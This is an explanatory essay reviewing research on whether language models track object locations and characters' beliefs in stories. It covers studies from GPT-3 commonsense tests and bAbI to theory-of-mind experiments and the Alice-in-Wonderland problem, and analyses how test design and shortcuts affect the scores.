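Part of the improvement comes from variation between runs. GPT-3 had already got two of Alexander's four repaired stories right in August 2020. In one, a dining table is wider than the doorway. In the printed run, the host saws a door in half, but in the other run in the log, the host takes the table apart. In the other story, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. The printed run changes the subject to the Cremation Association of North America, while in the unprinted one the cigarette butt gets stuck in the glass. Marcus and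 Davis marked both unprinted runs as successes. When a model's answers vary from run to run, anyone who collects its failures and retries them will see improvement, even if the model hasn't changed.

Davis and Marcus made a related criticism, that a person who re-tests only old failures can never detect deterioration. So for *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), they ran the whole set again on the newer model, text-davinci-002, at temperature 0.7. It correctly located George and the dry cleaning, and got five of the six tracking stories right, up from three. But it now had Peter call to say that he couldn't make it to dinner at his own house, and it counted five frogs where GPT-3 had correctly counted seven in 2020. The overall success rate rose from 45% to 50%, which Davis and Marcus called only a slight improvement.

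That comparison mixes two things. The 45% pools both settings from 2020, and the labels in the log show that they gave very different results:

| Runs | Success | Flawed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, temperature 0 | 48 (59%) | 5 (6%) | 29 (35%) |
| 2020, temperature 0.7 | 23 (31%) | 11 (15%) | 41 (55%) |
| 2022, temperature 0.7 | 40 (50%) | 8 (10%) | 32 (40%) |

The success rate rose by 19 points at the same temperature, but fell by about nine compared with the temperature-zero runs. The first comparison seems fairer, though the other settings also differed slightly, and Davis and Marcus marked the answers to their own questions both times. In either comparison, two years of development changed the score less than the choice of settings did, by their own reckoning.

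The newer model was also instruction-tuned, so these results don't establish that size fixed the failures, as claimed in Alexander's title, *AI Size Solves Flubs*. If the older model replied "I have a lot of clothes" because it didn't try to answer the question, rather than because it lost track of the story, instruction tuning alone could have fixed the problem.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus conceded that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had risen, but denied that anything had changed in kind. He wrote that his claim had never been about particular strings of words, and offered to bet that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, would within a day find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

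He is right that repairing one example doesn't repair the type. But his bet would have been a poor test of his own view. Suppose that a model fails only one question in fifty. The chance of finding at least one failure in 150 independent attempts, about as many as he and Davis had with GPT-3, is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

"We can still break it" is true both of a model that fails half the time and of one that hardly ever fails, because two people with a talent for hard questions could find failures in either. The published examples don't help to distinguish the two cases, because people select them. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (Davis, 2022) describes one collection as somewhat cherry-picked for failure and mentions leaving out about ten right answers to a single story.

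Alexander argued in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that if a small model reasons badly and a much larger one reasons noticeably better, it is odd to conclude that no model of the kind will ever reason well. This seems right, and it applies to the failures of 2020 generally. They showed GPT-3's limits, but Marcus needed a further argument to show that its successors would have the same limits.

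Marcus and Davis themselves described the limits of single examples in *How Not to Test GPT-3* (CACM, 2023). They wrote that a wrong answer to a simple question shows gaps in the system's understanding, and that a right answer to a complicated question unlike anything in its training is an interesting success. But they said that measuring how much one flawed system improves on another requires far more than six questions. Their claim about wrong answers is slightly too strong for a base model, as the dry-cleaner question shows, but it holds for George.

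### An object on a table

In January 2022 LeCun, who had by then been Marcus's opponent for several years, argued in the *Yann LeCun* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that text alone could never teach a machine how the physical world works. His example was that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He argued that this is so obvious that no text explains it, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, however large it became. The claim was strong enough that a few examples could refute it.

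Marcus's claims were about reliability, and a model can get many questions right and still be unreliable. LeCun's example was about what such a model could never learn, so right answers to fresh versions of it would count heavily against him. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, could answer questions of this kind. (OpenAI had trained it on images as well as text, but earlier text-only chat models could often answer them too.)

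Even if LeCun was right that nobody writes the rule down, people do write about bumping into tables and spilling coffee, and a model can predict the spill more easily if it represents the cup as moving with the table. LeCun kept to his broader position, later telling the Financial Times that language models "do not understand the physical world", according to PYMNTS's *Meta AI Head*.

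## Controlled tests of where an object ends up

Testing a model on a hand-written story produces one answer at a time, and someone chooses which answers to print. A program can instead generate thousands of stories from a template, record where each object is, and check every answer against that record. Researchers were doing this several years before GPT-2.

### People carrying things between rooms

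The best-known early set is the bAbI tasks, which Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) at Facebook introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. Their program simulates a small world, much like a text adventure game, in which characters walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. It turns these actions into sentences and reads the right answers off the simulation. There are twenty tasks, each meant to test one skill. The second is about objects that people carry, in stories of this kind:

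> Mary picked up the milk. Mary went to the garden. John went to the office.

A reader has to combine two sentences to work out that the milk is in the garden, because the sentence that describes the move doesn't mention the milk.

Weston and colleagues trained several systems on 1,000 questions per task, tested them on 1,000 others, and counted 95% accuracy as a pass. An LSTM, then a standard kind of neural network for text, scored only 20% on the carrying task. Their best system, a memory network, stores the sentences of a story and learns to pick out those that a question depends on. It scored 100% on the carrying task and averaged 93% over all twenty, with the help of training data that marked the relevant sentences.

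In 2015 a program could correctly answer every question about where the milk was. It could not have handled the story about Nadia's passport, because the tasks use only about 150 words. A typical task has four people, six places and three objects, and the same generator produces the training and test questions, so a system can score 100% by learning the generator's patterns. Weston and colleagues also released a version with the English words shuffled, so that no person could read it, and expected a good learning method to do about equally well on it. If a system does as well on the shuffled version, its high score is poor evidence that it understands English.

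"Towards AI-Complete Question Answering" presents its tasks as a way to compare learning methods, and warns that a system that solves them all is not necessarily close to full reasoning. It treats failure as more informative, since a system that can't work out where the milk is in a simple story will probably fail on real texts that need the same steps.

### Seven boxes

Large language models can attempt a test without any training on it. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) gave models only two worked examples before each item. An item lists the contents of seven numbered boxes, which can hold up to three objects each, and then up to 12 operations that put objects into a box, remove them, or move them from one box to another. The model then completes a sentence such as "Box 6 contains". The answer is right only if it names everything in the box and nothing else.

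In one item from the paper, Box 0 holds a painting and Box 1 a bell throughout. The other five boxes change like this:

| Operation | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 | Box 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | guitar | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical | disk, wire | glass, knife |
| Glass moves from 6 to 4 | guitar | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical, glass | disk, wire | knife |
| Gift goes into 5 | guitar | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical, glass | disk, wire, gift | knife |
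| Guitar moves from 2 to 6 | empty | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical, glass | disk, wire, gift | knife, guitar |
| Milk goes into 4 | empty | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical, glass, milk | disk, wire, gift | knife, guitar |
| Mirror and sheet leave 3 | empty | egg | chemical, glass, milk | disk, wire, gift | knife, guitar |

The question is about Box 6, so the answer is the guitar and the knife. Three shortcuts give wrong answers. Copying the opening description gives the glass and the knife, naming the latest arrival gives only the guitar, and listing everything ever mentioned with Box 6 gives all three objects. Kim and Schuster's baseline program randomly picks between zero and three of the objects mentioned with the box. If each number is equally likely, it gets this item right one time in twelve.

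Copying the opening description is the most dangerous shortcut, because it often gives the right answer. Kim and Schuster found this problem in an earlier test with beakers of coloured liquid, which Li and colleagues had used. In 62.7% of its questions, the beaker was in the same state as at the start, so a program that ignored every instruction would score 62.7%. The box test has the same weakness, because each operation changes at most two of the seven boxes. Kim and Schuster therefore reported separate scores for boxes whose contents had changed and boxes whose contents were the same as at the start.

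Flan-T5, a Google model with up to 3 billion parameters, scored high on the unchanged boxes and close to zero on the changed ones, so it was mostly copying the opening description. GPT-3 also repeated the description, and did so less accurately as the number of operations increased. Of the four models in the main comparison, only text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, consistently beat the baseline on changed boxes. Its accuracy fell with each operation, but after seven operations on a box it still named the exact contents more than a quarter of the time. It did almost as well when the two worked examples used different objects and phrasing from the test, so it was probably not just filling in a pattern.

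Kim and Schuster also directly measured the problem with the bAbI scores, that training on a test's own generator can inflate results. They trained T5, a small model with roughly 250 million parameters, on tens of thousands of box questions. It answered new questions from the same generator almost perfectly, but when the test used different objects and phrasing, it gave the right contents for only about half of the boxes that had changed.

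### Does computer code help?

Kim and Schuster compared six OpenAI models. The three GPT-3.5 models, which were trained on large amounts of code as well as text, did better than the three GPT-3 models, which were trained mainly on text. One of the GPT-3.5 models had no training on human feedback, so feedback could not explain the difference. Kim and Schuster suggested that training on code helps models track objects because a programmer has to know what value each variable holds at each point for a program to work. But all six models came from one company, which had published little about how it trained them.

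In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested whether training on code helps open models track entities. They compared base models with versions that, according to their developers, had been trained further on code. The code training clearly helped the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but it helped the smallest Llama 2 and Gemma much less. Extra training on mathematics made little consistent difference. The best model, the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Code Llama, scored 64.9% on boxes affected by at least one operation.

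The follow-up also best illustrates why boxes that were changed and boxes that were not should be scored separately. The original Llama with 7 billion parameters scored 97.93% on boxes that no operation had touched and 4.34% on the rest. Its overall score of 28.67% hides this difference and could be mistaken for a weak version of the skill.

I would attribute less of the gain to code than the follow-up's title suggests, if only because Code Llama was also trained on 500 billion more tokens than Llama 2. No model in the study was trained on a comparable amount of extra ordinary prose, so some of the gain may come from more training of any kind.

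### Tidying up a room

Drożdż and Heilbron's more basic objection was that the boxes test is closer to running a program than to reading. Nobody had measured how well people do on it, either. Kim and Schuster had only noted that they could do it themselves with the text in front of them, and that most people could not do it from memory. So in August 2026 Drożdż and Heilbron published a test that uses short stories about someone tidying a room.

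In a story at the lowest of five levels, Dora puts a book into a basket and pauses to check her phone. The question is where the book is. At the second level, the object moves once more. The third level has two objects and three places, the fourth has three of each, and the fifth has four of each. In one fourth-level story, Mia puts a pen into a box, notices a coin in a drawer, moves the coin to a basket, finds a wallet in the basket and puts the wallet into the box. The question may be about any of the three objects.

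Each level has explicit and implicit tests. In the explicit tests, people and models name the place. In the implicit tests, people choose between two continuations of the story that differ in where the character later picks up the object, and a model's probabilities count as its choice.

The researchers recruited 48 people online and tested them on the first four levels. They excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, leaving 41 people for the explicit test and 43 for the implicit one, with average scores of 75.3% and 79.3%. Explicit scores fell from 87.2% at the first level to 65.0% at the fourth, and implicit scores from 89.0% to 76.0%. Each extra level cut the odds of a right answer by about a third. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that complexity rather than length affects accuracy, but the more complex stories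 were also longer, and varying how recently the object was mentioned doesn't separate the two.

The results depend on model size. Implicit scores for Pythia, a family of open base models, rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters, barely better than guessing, to 89.6% with 12 billion. They reached the human level at 410 million. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, the two models with about 70 billion parameters, stayed near 100% on both tests at every level.

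Replacing the objects with made-up words, or with unlikely things such as a volcano or happiness, changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, even though the models assigned the stories with made-up words probabilities at least 10¹⁷ times lower.

In OLMo 2, another open family, instruction tuning raised explicit scores by up to 52.4 points, but the implicit score of the smallest model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. After tuning, explicit scores were 55.3% for the model with 1 billion parameters, 65.6% for the one with 13 billion and 93.5% for the one with 32 billion.

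People got about one question in eight wrong even at the first level, where there is one object in one place and nothing to update. Those errors must be lapses of attention or memory, and some of the errors at higher levels presumably are too. People had up to 40 seconds to read a story, then 15 seconds to read the question and answer it, whereas a model's input still contains the whole story when it answers. The large models clearly beat people who read the story once under a time limit, but people who could look back at the text would probably do much better. On the other hand, leaving out the weakest participants raised the human averages.

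### What the wrong continuation gives away

The result of an implicit test depends on which wrong answers it includes. The weak model from the passport example ranked "drawer" above "suitcase" and "suitcase" above "bag". It would fail a test that compared "suitcase" with "drawer" but pass one that compared "suitcase" with "bag", even though it had not tracked the passport's move.

Drożdż and Heilbron print one implicit item for each of their eleven combinations of level and object. In the first, Dora puts a photo into a bag. The right continuation has her take it out of the bag later, and the wrong one has her take it out of a drawer. The story never mentions a drawer, so a model can pass by preferring a word that has already appeared. Sorting all eleven items by the place in the wrong continuation gives this:

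| Place in the wrong continuation | Items |
|---|---|
| Never mentioned in the story | 3 |
| Mentioned, but only in sentences about other objects | 6 |
| Where the object used to be | 2 |

A program that prefers places the story has mentioned, and otherwise guesses, would get 3 items right and on average half of the other 8, for a score of 64%. A program that prefers places mentioned in the same sentence as the object would get 9 right and on average 1 of the other 2, for a score of 91%. This second program ignores the order of events, yet it would score higher than the people and slightly higher than the largest Pythia.

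Eleven items are a small sample of the 550 that each model answered, and the wrong places seem to vary at random. But at the first level, the story mentions only one place, so the wrong one can never have appeared in it. These calculations don't show that the models used such shortcuts, but they do mean that a human-level score on the implicit test is weak evidence that a small model updates locations. It is better evidence that the model connects each object with the right places when there are several, which GPT-2 failed to do with the keys in the pub. The test would be much stricter if the wrong continuation always used the object's previous place.

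The explicit test doesn't have this flaw, so the large models' near-perfect scores stand, but it does allow another shortcut. A program that finds the last sentence naming the object, and gives the last place in that sentence, would answer all eleven printed explicit questions correctly. Objects in these stories never move without being named, as a ring would if Dora put it into a bag and then put the bag into a drawer. The same is true of the boxes test. The bAbI story about the milk is harder than both later tests in this one respect.

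### Why the estimates of size differ

GPT-3 failed the boxes test despite having 175 billion parameters, while a model with 410 million parameters matched human performance on the tidying stories. Most of this gap comes from differences in what the two tests require.

The smaller number comes from the implicit test, where guessing gives 50%. The boxes test is explicit and requires a complete list. On the explicit version of the tidying stories, the tuned OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters scored 65.6%, below the human average, and only the one with 32 billion scored above it. The models' averages include the fifth level, which people didn't attempt, so this comparison slightly understates the models' performance. When both tests are explicit, the two lines of work give fairly similar results.

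The questions also differ in that one is about where an object is and the other is about what a container holds. A model can locate the coin using only the latest sentence about it, but to list the contents of Box 6, it has to find everything that was ever put in the box and exclude whatever was taken out.

Then there is the number of changes. Suppose that a model handles each change correctly 82% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. After one change it is right 82% of the time, and after seven

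0.82⁷ ≈ 0.25

which is roughly where text-davinci-003 stood after seven operations. The same model would look fairly good on a story in which the object moves once or twice.

GPT-3's results suggest that the boxes test can hide some ability. The model almost never gave the right answer for a box whose contents had changed, yet in 2020 it had correctly worked out that John and Susan were the sailors left in the bar. Drożdż and Heilbron likewise attribute the earlier, higher estimates to the procedural form of the boxes test. Their results can't show whether training on code is necessary, because the training data for both Pythia and OLMo 2 included some. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), which studies how models compute their answers, calls the ability revealed by the boxes test non-trivial but still limited.

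### When location is not enough

Readers usually have to infer what follows in a story from where things are and what happens to them. In *INTUIT*, Prunty, O’Flynn and colleagues tested this with versions of stories that differ in one small detail. In one story, somebody either gently sets down a glass ornament or drops it, and the question is what happens next. Harder versions add a second detail, such as how much the ornament is worth, which affects whether its owner will be upset. The four answers then cover every combination of broken or intact and upset or indifferent, so a reader has to get both inferences right.

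The researchers compared 147 people with four OpenAI models, and people generally did better. On stories with one inference, GPT-4o scored about three points lower than people, and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini were further behind. All four models' scores dropped more than people's when the answer depended on what an object is for or on what somebody intends. The models did relatively well when it depended on feelings.

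On the stories with two details, GPT-4o did at least as well as people overall. In the hardest condition, where both inferences mattered, the paper's statistical model gives an estimated accuracy of about 52% for people and about 55% for GPT-4o, compared with 25% for guessing. Prunty and colleagues suggest that people missed small differences in wording, such as whether someone was watching or looking away. Adding spelling errors to the stories lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by up to six points. People had a small lead over GPT-4o on the simpler stories, and a clearer lead over the smaller models.

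The tests so far only require the model to read, but *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Table, Book on Shelf* (Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) has it act in a text adventure called AdventureGame. The model has to deliver three objects to the right places in a house, for example a pillow, a book and a plate to the table. It types one command at a time, sees only the room it is in, and may have to open cupboards to find things. It has 50 turns to finish the task and type "done".

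o3-mini completed 73.4% of the 128 games and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.2%. Llama 3.3, which was nearly perfect on the tidying stories, completed 41.4%. In over half of its games it typed "done" when at least one object was in the wrong place. In one game it found the shelf where the book belonged while carrying the book, then went to the kitchen, put the book on a counter and produced a confused argument that this fulfilled the task.

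Some of these failures had causes other than poor tracking. Some games ended because the model left out the symbol that had to precede each command. Most models put objects on a side table because they had never entered the room with the real table, which is a failure to explore. Others tried to walk directly between rooms that had no connecting door, although the game had listed the exits. Jordan and colleagues didn't test people, but they are sure people would find the game trivial. They are probably right, though the tidying stories show that we shouldn't assume people would score 100%.

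### Longer stories

Real stories are much longer than any of these, and a fact from the first page may matter on the last. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) tested whether models notice when a story contradicts itself. They used a language model to divide old short stories into three acts, pick a fact from the first act, and rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts to create a plot hole. People checked each result and kept only the stories with real contradictions.

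The main set has 414 stories, averaging 731 words, and half of them contain a plot hole. Nine students of English judged 50 of the stories and were right 76% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored 76%, o1 about 70% and Llama 3.3 57%. Guessing would score 50%. With only 50 stories, the human figure could easily be off by ten points.

On a second set of stories, 1,200 to 4,000 words long, almost every model did about as well as guessing. The best, o1, scored 61%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 56%. Ahuja and colleagues give no human score for these stories, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is specific to models. Longer stories are harder partly because a contradiction involves at least two sentences, and a story four times as long has about sixteen times as many pairs to compare.

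Giving the models more room for written reasoning usually helped little. Raising o3-mini's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its accuracy on the shorter stories from 55% to 63%, but made it worse at identifying the sentences that contradicted each other. When the researchers read the models' explanations, they found entity-tracking errors, such as miscounting the characters still alive, and other errors, such as treating a character who was only pretending to be nice as a contradiction. People rarely made such mistakes and mostly overlooked details.

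Models also introduce plot holes when they write. In one fairy tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he chases the prince. A summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the waking, so the dragon appeared to chase the prince while still asleep.

The models in these last three tests date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do at the end of 2026. In the somewhat newer *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues had experts insert inconsistencies into long technical documents, and GPT-5 found 64% of them. That is well short of reliable, but the task is harder than finding a passport, and the documents are not stories.

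*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (late 2026) suggests that the content of a model's written reasoning affects accuracy more than its length does. It tested models on generated stories about where objects are and where characters believe them to be. Models that wrote out the complete state of the story after every step answered 86.6% of the questions correctly. Models that wrote a narration of roughly similar length answered 43.8% correctly, while those that wrote only the key sentences reached 69.4% with a small fraction of the text. As models wrote out the state less often, their accuracy fell to that of models that wrote no reasoning.

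Some software for writing novels now keeps such a record outside the prose. The system in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) has an entry for each character's location, possessions, goals and knowledge, which the model updates after every chapter. To write the next chapter, the model is given the outline and the entries but none of the earlier prose. This reduces the computation needed for a long novel, and it closely resembles the file of records Karttunen imagined in 1969. But if an update leaves out the passport, the model has no other source for its location when it writes the next chapter.

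## False-belief stories and small changes to them

To follow most stories, a reader has to keep track of what each character knows as well as where things are. Psychologists test this with false-belief stories, in which somebody moves an object while its owner is away:

> Nadia puts her passport in the drawer and goes out. While she is away, her brother moves it to the suitcase. Nadia comes home to fetch it.

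In an unexpected-transfer story, an object is moved without a character's knowledge, so the character will look for it in the wrong place. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced this kind of story in 1983, and the best-known version, by Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues, dates from 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to her own box. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) list the examiner's questions in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*: where the marble is, where it was at the beginning, and where Sally will look for it. Getachew and Saparov (2025) write in *Language Models Might Not Understand You* that children under about four and a half tend to answer the last question with the real location. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people.

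The two main questions about Nadia's passport need different records:

| Event | Who sees it | Where the passport is | Where Nadia believes it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia puts it in the drawer | Nadia | drawer | drawer |
| Nadia goes out | Nadia | drawer | drawer |
| Her brother moves it | her brother | suitcase | drawer |

To fill in the last column, a reader has to track where the passport is and who saw each move. In terms of Karttunen's files, the reader keeps a separate file for each character and changes it only when that character sees or hears about something. If Nadia watches from the doorway while her brother moves the passport, her file changes too, and she will look in the suitcase. To answer where her brother thinks she will look, the reader needs a file on Nadia's beliefs inside her brother's file.

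But a program can pass the standard test without any of this by answering "Where is it?" with the last place mentioned and "Where will she look?" with the first.

The other common type, the unexpected-contents story, has a misleading label instead of a move. In one example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate.

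### Forty stories and their controls

The popcorn story comes from Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, who gave 20 stories of each type to a series of language models. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the stories in 2021, so the models could not have copied the answers to them, though their training data probably included the Sally and Anne story. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that GPT-4 solved 95% of the stories, and suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of better language skills.

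The character was mistaken in all forty stories, so a model could do well by assuming that characters are always wrong. After criticism from reviewers, Kosinski rewrote the stories and gave each one three controls in which the character's belief is true. In the popcorn story's controls, Sam looks inside the bag, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. In the transfer stories' controls, the owner watches the move, or hears about it, or the object goes back where it was. Kosinski also swapped the two places or contents in every version, which made eight versions of each story, each with one question about the facts and one about the belief. A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 questions correctly.

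Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gives the new scores, which were much lower for the older models:

| Model | Original stories | Rewritten, with controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 75% |

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), has the same main figures. Rewriting the stories lowered davinci-003's score from 90% to 60%, and adding the controls lowered it to 20%. Much of the model's original success therefore did not depend on what the character had seen.

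The scoring rule is harsh, which makes these percentages easy to misread. If a model's errors were independent, a score of 20% would mean that it answered about 90% of the individual questions correctly, since

0.904¹⁶ ≈ 0.20

A score of 75% would correspond to about 98%. Kosinski compares GPT-4's score with that of six-year-olds, but the studies of children typically used a more lenient rule, so the comparison is rough and probably unfair to GPT-4. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people and also found that GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on false beliefs.

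Kosinski also gave GPT-4 a story one sentence at a time and measured its predictions after each. In the story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and then Mark moves the cat to a box. After the move, the probability GPT-4 assigned to the cat being in the basket fell from about 100% to zero, while the probability it assigned to John looking there stayed near 100%. GPT-4 thus distinguished where the cat was from where John would look, which correspond to the last two columns of the passport table.

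### Eight small changes

Soon after the preprint appeared, the psychologist Tomer Ullman took two of its stories, about the popcorn and the cat, and changed details that should change the answer. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he tested davinci-003, then the best model in Kosinski's study. The last column shows the probability that the model, when asked what the character believed, gave to the old answer, which was "chocolate" for the bag and the original container for the cat.

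| Story | Change | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam cannot read | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Cat | Mark has told John that he will move the cat | 97% |
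| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The answers also depended on the wording of the question. In a version of the transparent-bag story where Sam is delighted with her find and the prompt is about what she loves eating, "popcorn" was the more likely answer, at 58%. Ullman first reported a failure here too, but then traced it to an extra space in the prompt, which had made "chocolate" more likely.

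Ullman concluded that the model probably had nothing like theory of mind, and argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score. His analogy is a machine that correctly answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261. It would score over 99%, but it has evidently not learned to multiply. The analogy is useful for judging whether a model applies a general rule, but less so for estimating how often it will be right.

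Kosinski replied that a few failures chosen by a critic don't show how common failures are. This is true, but his own controls then showed that failures of this kind were common in davinci-003. He also argued that a model might fail the transparent versions because it doesn't understand transparency, not because it can't reason about beliefs.

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this idea. They took 14 stories with transparent containers and added one piece of information at a time, to find out which missing step caused the failure. They sampled 20 answers to each version. GPT-4's results were:

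| Wording | Correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90% |
| She also recognises what the label says | 27% |

Explaining transparency made no difference, so the word itself was probably not the problem. GPT-4 improved when the story said that the character looked at the container, and improved far more when it said that she recognised the contents. The last row shows that the extra length and the word "recognises" were not enough to produce the gain. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was missing the common-sense inference from seeing a thing to recognising it. That only partly helps Kosinski, because false-belief stories are meant to test the ability to work out what people know from what they have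 seen.

### The familiar answer

Shapira and colleagues expanded on Ullman's eight examples by applying his changes to Kosinski's forty original stories wherever they fitted. GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time on the unchanged transfer stories, but never when the containers were transparent or the object was on them instead of in them. The older davinci-002 scored 67% and 71% on those two changes, respectively.

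A program that always predicts that the owner will look in the old place would score 100% on the standard stories and zero on these two changes, which is nearly the same pattern as GPT-4's. But it would also score zero when someone tells the owner about the move, where GPT-4 scored 83%. So GPT-4's answers reflected what the character knew to some extent, but not when the character had to learn it by looking around the room.

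Shapira and colleagues took the results as evidence that the models relied on shortcuts. Their title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner. They suggest two reasons for the shortcuts. People seldom write down the obvious, so stories in which someone looks for an object and simply finds it would be rare in the training text. Chat models are also trained to be helpful, so they may treat every detail in a prompt as important, including a label that no longer matters.

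### Belief questions in generated stories

By 2025, models had had many chances to learn the published stories and Ullman's changes to them. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked for further controls to rule out simpler explanations, such as associative learning, in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to the journal that published Kosinski's study. Getachew and Saparov's program, StorySim, partly addresses this problem by generating new stories.

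The researchers write a storyboard that fixes the characters, the rooms, the doors between them, the length of the story and a few key events. The program fills in the rest at random without contradicting the storyboard. In most of the tests, eight people move between rooms in a story of 100 events. When someone leaves a room, the others in it see where that person is going, and characters elsewhere see nothing. For example, Bob sees Alice leave for room 3, and she later goes to room 5 without his knowledge. Bob should still think she is in room 3.

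Getachew and Saparov first compared the Sally–Anne story with random stories that were also five events long. GPT-4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 answered every Sally–Anne question correctly, but scored only 75% and 87% on the random stories. This is good evidence that familiarity had inflated the scores on the classic test.

The main comparison used a harder question, such as "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" As a control, the researchers asked what they call a world-modelling question, which has the same answer but doesn't mention beliefs. It asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. A further control replaced the people with objects, which were moved by someone outside the story.

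Most of the models did better on the world-modelling questions than on the belief questions. The exceptions were GPT-4, R1 and Llama 3.2, and R1 had the highest score on beliefs. GPT-5.4, the newest model, did very well on the world-modelling questions but struggled with the belief questions. Nearly all the models were also better at keeping track of people than objects. In the Llama 3.1 family, larger models did better on belief questions.

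Getachew and Saparov conclude that models find it harder to reason about mental states than about events. But the control is also easier in another way, because it specifies the event to find, the one where all three characters were together. For the belief question, the model must work out which of the 100 events matters, and some of GPT-5.4's difficulty may come from that search. Twelve students who each answered 50 belief questions about such stories were right 96% of the time on average.

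The researchers found no tendency for models to give Alice's final location, which they had expected because it comes later in the story. In separate tests, varying the number of events between the move that Bob saw and the one he missed had no consistent effect. In many of the errors, the model gave no location. GPT-4 often replied that it didn't have enough information, and R1 often ran out of room while writing its reasoning. Apart from these, the most common error was to name the place where the characters had first been together. o3-mini was the best model on questions about one person's belief but the worst on beliefs about beliefs, where it made this error far more often than GPT-4 or R1. In these cases the models relied too much on an early event and missed a later update, as a weak model does when it answers that Nadia's passport is still in the drawer.

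### Alice's brother

The same method works for problems that don't involve belief. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a short family puzzle called the Alice in Wonderland problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? If they all have the same parents, the answer is M + 1 regardless of N, because Alice is also his sister.

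The researchers changed only the two numbers, keeping both at seven or below, and asked each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 averaged about 48% correct, but its accuracy varied widely, from almost always right on one version to almost never right on another. GPT-4 had 60 trials per version, so if its true rate were 50%, chance would typically shift the measured rate by only about six points. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, with similar variation between versions. Most other models of the time scored far lower, often zero.

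Models were much more consistent on control questions about the same family. They usually answered correctly when asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The total number of girls is also M + 1, so neither the arithmetic nor counting Alice as a girl was the obstacle. The difficulty seems to come from having to count from her brother's position, where Alice is one of the sisters.

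Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after Nezhurina and colleagues published the problem, solved nearly every version of it. But it did badly on a slightly longer, still unpublished variant that named both Alice and her brother Bob. The researchers suspect that the original problem had leaked into the model's training data. They reproduced the pattern by training a small Llama model on examples of the original. Leakage could therefore explain the result, though a month is a short time for a new problem to get into a model's training.

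Reasoning models did better, but the accuracy of many still varied widely between versions of the problem. On a version about friends instead of siblings, R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%. o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across three newer versions, with little variation. One model trained on R1's written reasoning scored 94% on competition mathematics problems but 0.3% on the friends problem. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the study can't show whether this variation persists in the models of late 2026.

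### When a change looks like a mistake

Changing the number of Alice's brothers leaves an ordinary problem, with nothing to suggest an error in the text. Some of Ullman's changes are odder. A false label on a transparent bag, for example, has little point unless it will mislead someone. A reader might assume the author made a mistake and answer the usual question instead.

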